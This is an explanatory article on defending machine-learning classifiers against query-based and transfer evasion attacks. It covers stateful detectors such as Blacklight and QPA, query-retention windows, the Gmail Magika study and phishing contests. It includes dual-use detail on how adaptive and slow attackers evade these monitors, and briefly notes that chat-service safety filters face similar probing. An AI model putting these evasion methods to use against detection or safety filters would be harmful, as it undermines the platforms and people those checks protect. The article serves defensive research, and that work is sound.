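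The researchers also tested attackers who knew about the defence and tried to avoid it. The most effective attack succeeded in 76% of attempts but still triggered 97 alarms. At the illustrative price of $0.50 per account, 97 accounts would cost $48.50. Another attack triggered 82 alarms but succeeded in only 14% of attempts, even though its goal was easier.

An attacker could learn something about the secret neural network by seeing which query led to a cancellation. The platform can reduce this risk by delaying the cancellation. In one version, the delay gives the attacker at most 10% more queries per account, so the attack that needed 97 accounts would still need about 88.

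A similar approach can detect some attempts to copy a model. According to Hooda and colleagues, a system called SEAT can force an attacker to create as many as 65 accounts to steal one model. SEAT works against extraction attacks that produce new queries by altering earlier ones.

### One store for the whole service

If each account's queries are stored separately, a new account starts with an empty record. This matters more now that attacks need fewer queries. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reports that HopSkipJump needed a median of 957 queries on CIFAR-10. At 51 queries per account, that would take 19 accounts and cost $9.50 at the same illustrative price.

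Their own system, Blacklight, keeps one store for all users and rejects any query that resembles an earlier one. It first rounds the colour values (0 to 255) in steps of 50, which removes most tiny changes. It then arranges the values in one row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, or 50 for larger pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values and therefore 3,053 runs of 20.

Blacklight turns each run into a number called a hash, using a one-way scrambling function and a secret random value. It sorts the hashes numerically and keeps the top 50 as the picture's fingerprint. If a new picture shares more than 25 hashes with any one stored fingerprint, Blacklight rejects it.

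Similar pictures have similar fingerprints because a small change affects few runs. Changing one colour value alters at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so on average it affects no more than about 0.33 of the fingerprint's 50 hashes (50 × 20/3,053). The secret value makes it hard for an outsider to predict which hashes Blacklight will keep.

The researchers ran five attacks on ImageNet photographs. Each attack had to produce a specific wrong label, which takes more queries than producing just any wrong label.

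| Attack | Median queries without Blacklight | Average queries until first detection | Share of attack queries detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECO | 3,066 | 2 | 99.9% |
| NES, using scores | 10,213 | 3 | 97.6% |
| HopSkipJump | 12,625 | 7 | 98.3% |
| Boundary Attack | 69,509 | 48 | 94.9% |
| NES, using labels only | Over 100,000 | 6 | 95.2% |

When Blacklight rejected the queries it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Its weakest results were against the Boundary Attack on smaller pictures, where it detected 62% to 69% of the queries.

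By comparison, the system with separate stores detected less than 2% of attack queries on CIFAR-10, and between 78% and 100% of the attacks eventually succeeded. This comparison favours Blacklight because it assumes that attackers can replace cancelled accounts without limit. Chen and colleagues never expected their system, which empties an account's store after each alarm, to detect most queries. They measured its success by the number of accounts an attacker loses.

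Rejecting a query also harms honest users less than cancelling an account, because someone whose picture raises a false alarm loses only one upload. And the platform doesn't have to work out which accounts belong to the same attacker. But rejecting queries works only if the system detects nearly all of the attack queries, because the prober still learns from the rest.

Blacklight raised false alarms for less than 0.1% of the test pictures. It could check a fingerprint against 100,000 stored ones in a few milliseconds, whereas comparing one full photograph with a million others took 23 minutes on the researchers' server. Blacklight looks up each hash directly instead of going through every stored picture, so the time hardly grows as more are stored. Each fingerprint takes at most 1,600 bytes, so a million take up about 1.6 gigabytes.

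### Looking at many queries together

These results did not hold against attackers who adapted to the defence. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) raised the success rate of attacks against several stateful defences from almost 0% to almost 100%. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models* (2026) found further weaknesses in systems whose designers had claimed complete protection. It also reported that randomly cropping and resizing the inputs cut attackers' success by up to 26.5%.

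One response is to look at relations among many queries instead of one pair at a time. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) link each new query to the earlier query it most resembles, unless the resemblance is too weak to be meaningful. An evasion attack produces a large group of linked queries. Most ordinary pictures remain unlinked, as did 84% of harmless queries in one test.

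Each group's score is the sum of the similarities along its links. Suppose a system that compares pairs raises an alarm at a similarity of 0.5, and each of a prober's 100 queries after the first has a similarity of 0.3 to an earlier one. No pair triggers the alarm, but the 99 links give the group a score of 29.7, far higher than a few holiday pictures would get.

The system, called QPA, then applies a statistical test for outliers. The test calculates

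G = (highest score − average score) / standard deviation,

and treats the highest-scoring group as suspicious if G is too large to be a plausible coincidence. Next, a small neural network examines the group's shape to remove false alarms. In one experiment, leaving this step out raised the false-alarm rate from 0% to 5.3%.

In tests with six attacks on four image datasets, where 1% of the queries came from an attack, QPA detected 96% of the attack queries and raised false alarms for 0.04% of the harmless ones. Blacklight detected 71% of the attack queries. QPA first detected an attack after an average of 20 queries, compared with about five for Blacklight. QPA added between 2 and 15 milliseconds per query.

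Adaptive attackers succeeded in 4% of attempts on average against QPA and in 78% against Blacklight. QPA did worst against one attack on CIFAR-10, which succeeded in 20% of attempts because some needed fewer than ten queries, and QPA can't detect a group that small.

Real probes would make up much less than 1% of queries. If one query in 100,000 were a probe, the same detection rates would produce about 42 false alarms for every correct one.

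### Scores that drift

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, also use changes in the classifier's scores over time as evidence. The platform can use these scores even if it never shows them to users. In an evasion attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the scores tend to drift as the prober approaches the decision boundary. The scores of similar but harmless pictures should vary without a pattern.

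Their system first collects sequences of similar queries, using a more sensitive threshold than Blacklight. Once a sequence contains 15 queries, the system applies the Ljung–Box test, which checks whether each score is related to the ones before it. For a sequence of n scores, the test calculates

Q = n(n + 2) × Σ ρₖ² / (n − k),

where ρₖ is the correlation between scores that are k places apart, and the sum runs over the chosen values of k. The system raises an alarm if random variation would produce such a large Q less than 2.5% of the time.

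For example, with 15 scores and k = 1, the test compares only neighbouring scores. If their correlation is 0.6, Q is about 6.6, which random variation would exceed only about 1% of the time, so the system raises an alarm. If the correlation is 0.3, Q is about 1.6, which random variation would exceed about 20% of the time, so the sequence passes.

The researchers compared this system with Blacklight on four kinds of sequences, using 100 sequences of each kind and 50 ImageNet-sized pictures per sequence. They also tested a version of Blacklight tuned for the highest overall accuracy. The table shows how many sequences each system identified as attacks.

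| Kind of sequence | Blacklight | Tuned Blacklight | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy copies of one photograph | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive stills from a camera | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Blacklight could avoid the false alarms only by missing more than half of the attacks, while the new system made no mistakes. The new system did less well when the researchers mixed attacks into a longer stream of ImageNet photographs and camera stills. It still detected nearly every attack query, but its false-positive rate averaged 6% and reached 9% in one test, compared with an average of 42% for Blacklight.

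Two adaptive attacks also failed against the new system within 50,000 queries. But the researchers tried each attack on only 20 pictures from each collection, so the results are compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%.

The system needs little memory or computing time. It used about 25 megabytes of memory in the ImageNet tests and took about 5 milliseconds per query on one processor core.

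However, drifting scores can have innocent causes. A camera that films someone walking towards it may produce steadily rising scores for "person". Someone whose holiday photograph was wrongly removed may resubmit it, cropped a little more each time, until the platform accepts it. These queries would have the same pattern as an attack, although 15 attempts would be unusual.

### Why honest pictures raise alarms

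A stateful defence can't avoid false alarms entirely without missing attacks. If the platform relaxes the threshold so that less similar pictures count as a match, it catches more probing but also more coincidences. Hooda and colleagues formalised this trade-off, starting with a simple model in which the feature extractor rounds each number describing a picture to the nearest whole number. The system raises an alarm if two pictures round to the same values. In this model,

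detection rate ≤ 1 − p(1 − f),

where f is the false-positive rate and p is the chance that a prober's random change alters the rounded result when the original values are whole numbers. If a picture is described by only one number, the change has to be larger than 0.5. For random changes with a standard deviation of 0.25, p is about 4.6%, so with a false-positive rate of 0.1% the system can detect at most 95.5% of the queries. For a standard deviation of 0.5, p rises to 32% and the limit falls to 68%. Accepting a false-positive rate of 10% would raise this limit only to about 71%.

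The researchers also proved a more general version that doesn't depend on rounding. The limit on detection is higher when ordinary pictures differ more from one another, and lower when the prober makes larger changes. Experiments with up to a million pictures from each of two collections showed the same pattern. But larger changes also give the prober a less accurate estimate of the decision boundary nearby.

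Most laboratory tests use collections of unrelated photographs, which makes detection look easier than it would be on a social platform. Real users upload similar images, such as several shots of one sunset, frames from the same video or new photographs of an item they are selling. When Li, Zhang and colleagues treated the frames of 100 face videos as separate queries, Blacklight raised false alarms for 32% of them and QPA for 0.23%. QPA's rate was lower because the frames tended to form several small groups instead of one large one.

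Reposts are a particular problem for a store that covers the whole service. If 100,000 people share the same joke image, Blacklight would accept the first copy and reject nearly all the others. The platform could let exact copies through and reuse its earlier decision, since a prober learns nothing new from them. But people often crop an image or add a caption before reposting it, and apps may resize it, so many reposts are not exact copies.

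The platform could also consider who uploads the pictures. An account that posts a thousand versions of a joke is suspicious, though the same pictures would probably be harmless if a thousand people had posted one each. This check is less useful against a prober with many accounts, because uploads spread across them may look like ordinary reposts.

A larger store also produces more false alarms. Suppose a new picture has a one in ten million chance of matching any particular stored picture by coincidence. If matches are independent, 10,000 stored pictures produce a false alarm for 0.1% of new uploads, one million for about 10%, and ten million for 63%. A platform that wants a larger store therefore needs a stricter threshold or further checks, such as those in QPA.

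### How long must the store remember?

A slow prober can escape detection if the store deletes earlier queries before later ones arrive. Suppose a system needs n similar queries to raise an alarm, and a prober spreads Q queries evenly over T days. The store then has to keep each query for at least

M = (n − 1) × T/Q

days. The table applies this formula to the query counts that Debenedetti and colleagues measured for RayS and HopSkipJump. It assumes that every query resembles the others closely enough to count.

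| System | Fewest similar queries needed | RayS (328) over 90 days | RayS (328) over a year | HopSkipJump (1,752) over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 2 | 7 hours | 1 day | 5 hours |
| QPA, or Lee and colleagues' system | About 15 | 4 days | 16 days | 3 days |
| Chen and colleagues' system | 51 | 14 days | 56 days | 10 days |

Keeping records for two months would therefore be enough for all three cases. The last row assumes that the prober uses only one account. If the prober divided RayS's 328 queries evenly among ten accounts, no account would reach 51, however long the platform kept its records.

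Papers on these systems mostly suggest storing queries for less time. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if a store keeps queries for 100 hours, their most effective attack would take more than a year to finish without triggering an alarm. The Blacklight paper suggests emptying the store every day or two. With daily resets, the fastest attack tested on CIFAR-10 took an average of 1,092 days, because it could make only about one useful query a day.

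QPA also clears its stored queries every 24 hours. Its designers estimate that an attack would then take 333 days, based on an average of 6,721 queries per attack and the 20 that a prober can send before the first detection. But this average includes some very slow attacks. One attack in the same tests needed only 167 queries on CIFAR-10, which would take a little over eight days at 20 a day. A daily reset is therefore too frequent to stop the most efficient attacks. Deleting each query a fixed time after it arrives would at least avoid emptying the whole store at once.

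A small service can practically keep query records for longer. Chen and colleagues store 512 bytes per picture, so a month of uploads at 50 a day takes up less than a megabyte per account. An entire social network would need much more storage. If each of the five billion daily writes that Facebook reported in 2011 had contained one picture, Blacklight's fingerprints would have taken up about 8 terabytes a day, or 480 terabytes over two months. A large company could store this much, but it would also have to search it within milliseconds for every upload.

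Old queries can also help investigators after an attack. *SEA* (2023) describes a system that uses the record of one attack to recognise the same method later. Its top prediction was correct more than 90% of the time. It also revealed bugs in attack software. For example, two attacks in one popular package sent more than half of their queries twice. The method also works for text classifiers. Monitoring across requests is relevant to safety filters on AI chat services too, since they also face automated probing.

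Storing queries for a long time creates privacy risks, however. The store may contain traces of pictures that users have deleted or that the platform never published. Keeping fingerprints instead of pictures reduces this risk, but anyone with access to the store and its secret value could still check whether it contains a particular photograph, such as one from a protest. If the platform also recorded who sent each query, that person could find out who uploaded the photograph. Blacklight changes its secret value whenever it empties the store, so fingerprints from different periods can't be compared. A platform that kept fingerprints for two months would have to use the same value throughout.

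A platform could limit these risks by deleting most fingerprints after a few days and keeping only suspicious groups for longer. QPA already keeps the 20 most suspicious groups in fast memory and moves the others to disk. But a slow prober's first few queries look ordinary, so the platform might delete their fingerprints before they form a suspicious group.

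## Which attacks need too few queries to be stopped?

Rate limits, automation detection and stateful detection all need a series of queries to work, and some attacks don't produce one. In a transfer attack, the attacker searches for an input that works on a model they own and sends the platform only the finished input. An attacker who knows the subject well can also replace thousands of small random changes with a few good guesses.

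### Transfer attacks

Transfer attacks work because models trained for the same task on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model and calculates its gradient, which shows how the model's score would change if each input value rose slightly. Estimating the gradient through queries alone takes many queries, but an attacker with a copy of the model can get it from a single calculation. The attacker uses the gradient to adjust an input until the substitute misclassifies it, then submits that input to the target and hopes it makes the same mistake.

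Attackers can also combine transfer with querying, as in the attacks on CLIP that took their initial guesses from other models. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) calls such combinations hybrid attacks.

### Gmail's file-type classifier

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack on Gmail with Google's permission. Gmail checks attachments for malware in three stages. A fast scan looks for known malware, classifiers then identify the file's type, and a scanner specialised in that type examines the file closely. Running every specialised scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive. But if a classifier mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF goes to a scanner that isn't designed to catch it.

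One of these classifiers is Magika, Google's open-source neural network. It reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, from the beginning, middle and end. At the time of the study, Gmail used the same model as the public version, so an attacker could download an exact copy of the target. The researchers sent only a few files through Gmail to confirm that the models matched.

The first test covered 1,130 files of 113 types and did not require the altered files to keep working. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify about 90% of them. The second test covered seven common file types and allowed only changes that left the file usable. This raised the number of bytes needed for a 90% success rate to 13, and with more changes the attack always succeeded.

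These rates measure success against Magika alone. To test all of Gmail, the researchers sent a malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and it arrived. They had picked a PDF that popular antivirus scanners missed, and they also had to change it to get past Gmail's other file-type checks. After those changes, some recipients' computers might not have been able to open it.

### Keeping the model different from the public one

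Several ways of giving Gmail a private model that differed from the public one were tested as a remedy. Most failed against an attacker who could train enough substitute models.

| Defence | Benefit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from a different random starting point | Success with 10 changed bytes fell from 90% to 35% | Attackers regained most of the loss by training several substitutes |
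| Use a different network design | Fewer attacks transferred | A varied set of substitutes helped the attacker |
| Read different parts of each file | Far fewer attacks transferred from a single substitute | Success rose above 90% with up to 4,096 substitutes |
| Train the private model on altered files | Resisted small changes | Accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when training covered 10-byte changes, and below 90% for 15 bytes |
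| Make the public model deliberately dissimilar | Fewer attacks transferred from a single substitute | Attackers could train more substitutes in the same way |
| Scramble each file with a secret key | Success was 20% with 50 changed bytes | Doesn't stop an attacker who has the key or can send very many queries |

Google deployed the last of these. It uses part of AES, a standard encryption method that normally scrambles data in ten or more rounds. Gmail applies one round to the bytes that Magika reads, and the private model is trained to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. An attacker without the key can't predict how changing a file will change the model's input. One round adds less than a microsecond per file, but more rounds would make the model much less accurate.

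The 20% success rate came from an attacker with 512 substitutes, each trained with a different key. Nasr and colleagues suspect that some of these successes were ordinary mistakes on heavily altered files. But even a 20% success rate is useful to someone who can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of m attempts succeeds is

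1 − (1 − s)ᵐ.

With s = 0.2, ten attempts give an 89% chance. No email provider could set a rate limit low enough to prevent ten attachments.

The secret key does make rate limits more useful in another way. The researchers report that searching directly against the defended model works better than transferring an attack to it. An attacker who wants a high success rate therefore has to query the live system, where the platform can count the queries.

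### How many queries do services allow?

Some services already allow too few queries for most published attacks. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and asked how many queries outsiders could send to their systems. They compared the answers with the minimum query counts in a review of black-box evasion attacks.

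| Number of queries | Practitioners whose system allows this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, access was mostly all or nothing. Limits under 100 queries would rule out nine of the eleven attacks but would not stop an input prepared in advance for a transfer attack. Some systems accept inputs from outsiders without showing them any result, which prevents ordinary probing but not a transfer attack. Grosse and colleagues therefore call for more research on transfer. Their respondents were volunteers, about a third of them from companies with fewer than 50 employees, so the survey's percentages may not apply to large platforms.

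A few attacks also succeed by luck before a detector has enough queries to recognise them. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran the Square Attack 100 times against a small image classifier protected by Blacklight, the stateful defence that looks for similar pictures. The attack succeeded 24 times, after an average of 12 queries. When they used a classifier trained on altered pictures instead, it succeeded only 13 times, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 93% to 83%.

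### The 2021 phishing contest

Human expertise can also reduce the number of queries. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest in which teams received ten phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The teams had to change the pages' code so that seven detectors would accept them, without changing how the pages looked. Each query returned the detector's estimate of the probability that the page was phishing, and the team succeeded if this was below 0.1. Ties in the number of successes went to the team with the fewest queries.

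Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors in the 42 days of the contest:

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

Submitting all ten pages to all seven detectors took 70 queries, so the winners used fewer queries than five full rounds would take. The first three teams relied on their knowledge of web pages and phishing, while the fourth probably automated most of its work.

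The winning attack used the fewest queries. But two scientists from the security company Kaspersky worked on it and finished on the last day, whereas the third-placed competitor worked alone and finished on day 12. If everyone had worked full time from the start, the winners would have spent 84 person-days and the third-placed competitor 12. The real figures are unknown because the organisers recorded only when the teams submitted pages.

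The scoring rule also encouraged teams to save queries. From day 12, the public leaderboard showed that winning would take fewer than 608 queries. The winners said they first considered copying the detectors, which takes many queries but perhaps less human effort, but changed their minds after seeing a rival's score of 343. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this account because that score appeared only on day 41, ten days after the winners' first submission. They still conclude that the two best scores would probably have been higher without the third-placed competitor's early result.

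Criminals have no reason to use fewer queries unless making more has some downside for them. A limit of 50 queries a day, like X's current limit on original posts, would have stretched the fourth team's attack to 200 days. It would hardly have delayed the third-placed competitor, who averaged about 51 queries a day over 12 days.

Raising the price of accounts would also affect some attacks much more than others. Suppose that half of all queries lead to a flag, each account lasts seven flags and costs $0.50, and labour costs $200 a day. The third-placed competitor's attack would take 44 accounts and 12 days of work, and cost $2,422. Making accounts ten times as expensive would raise this by only 8%. If the fourth team needed two days to write its software, its attack would cost about $757, and the same price increase would raise this to $3,965.

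The contest was easier than probing a platform in some respects, since the detectors returned exact scores and no one was banned. But the contestants had to beat seven detectors at once.

A contest in 2020 also rewarded expertise. Participants built malware detectors, and others then tried to get 50 malicious files past them. The winning detector included a defence against people who repeatedly queried it and adjusted their files. It stopped 77% of the files submitted in the attack phase, but the winning attackers used a simple, well-known technique to get all 50 of their files past every detector.

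### What phishers actually did

To find out what real criminals do, Apruzzese and colleagues looked at pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence. In July 2022, the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages that imitated the 40 most commonly targeted websites, and passed 9,174 uncertain cases to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through screenshots of these cases until they had found 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to fool the detector.

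Of the 4,600 screenshots, 100 were suspicious. The other 4,500, or 98%, were simply unlike the detector's training data, for example because a company had a new logo. The suspicious pages used simple tricks, such as blurred or cropped logos and altered company names, some of which phishers have used for decades. None of these tricks requires calculating a gradient, and the researchers think it unlikely that the phishers did so, though they say they could only be certain by asking them.

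The method also makes sophisticated attacks hard to find. The sample included only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it excluded any page the detector confidently accepted. The researchers also judged the pages by eye, and gradient-based changes can be too small to see. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but weak evidence that nobody uses more advanced methods.

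### Do attackers avoid probing because rate limits work?

Facebook's automation layer is meant to block repeated querying. Researchers have found few signs of the attacks that such querying makes possible, but the phishing pages they studied came from a different company's system, so the finding doesn't show how well Facebook's rate limits work. A phisher could check the other company's decision on a page only by subscribing to its product and waiting for the page to appear on a blocklist.

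Attackers may not need to probe systematically. In 2022 Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why his team should give priority to adversarial examples when many attacks of more common kinds already got past detection. He argued that optimising a malicious file is easier than building software that can produce many different files with no obvious trait in common. An attacker without such software, he said, would soon find all their files blocked.

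Probing may also go unnoticed. Eykholt and colleagues reviewed four documented cases in which the operators seemed to have done nothing to prevent probing. In one, two fraudsters fed computer-generated faces to a Chinese facial-recognition system in 2018 and used the resulting false identities to issue fake tax invoices. The system appears to have set no limit on their attempts. Security researchers carried out the other three attacks.

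*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients, but it cites the 2022 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new evidence. It also argues that the benefits of most defences against gradient-based attacks don't justify their drawbacks.

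### Criminals who test in private

Recent incidents show that malware authors test their work against detectors, often where the defender can't see it. On 27 May 2025, US, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized four web domains that offered such tests and related services (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*). One was AVCheck, which Dutch police called one of the most widely used services of its kind (INCIBE, *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*).

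VirusTotal, a legitimate service that checks files with many antivirus products, stores every file and can later identify it as malware, heise explains in *Operation Endgame*. Criminals therefore paid AVCheck to test their files discreetly, which left antivirus companies little chance of noticing the tests.

Criminals also buy, sell and rent access to the security products that large companies use, according to Risky Business' *Security vendors are constantly being attacked*. Vendors try to keep criminals out because anyone with access can test and refine an attack before using it.

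In June 2026, ThaiCERT's *Threat Actors Leverage AI to Develop Automated Malware Testing Platform* reported that attackers had used AI to build a system that automatically tested malware against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Researchers discovered the system after suspicious files set off security alerts. Criminals therefore do use automated probing, at least for malware.

None of these incidents involved a social network's content classifier. Criminals can run an antivirus product on their own computers, but they can't buy a copy of Facebook's nudity detector, so they have to query the live platform or use a similar model. Rate limits therefore probably matter more for content classifiers. The public evidence doesn't show how many people try to attack them.

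### What has to cover the gap

Against attacks that need few queries, a platform has to rely on other defences:

- **A more robust classifier** helps however the attacker found the input. But Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe a decade of slow progress even on simple versions of the problem.
- **Frequent retraining** can make an attacker's substitute out of date, but only if it changes the classifier's decisions. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, built copies of 11 antivirus products that matched 97% of the originals' decisions, and seven months later the agreement had fallen by only 1.59%.
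- **Several independent signals** force the attacker to fool different systems with one input. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) found that a fixed edit to phishing emails had no effect on one detector but made another miss 62% of the emails it had previously caught.
- **Human review** works well against changes too small for people to notice, because a forbidden picture still looks forbidden to a moderator. Something has to bring the picture to the moderator's attention first, such as a user report or an uncertain score.
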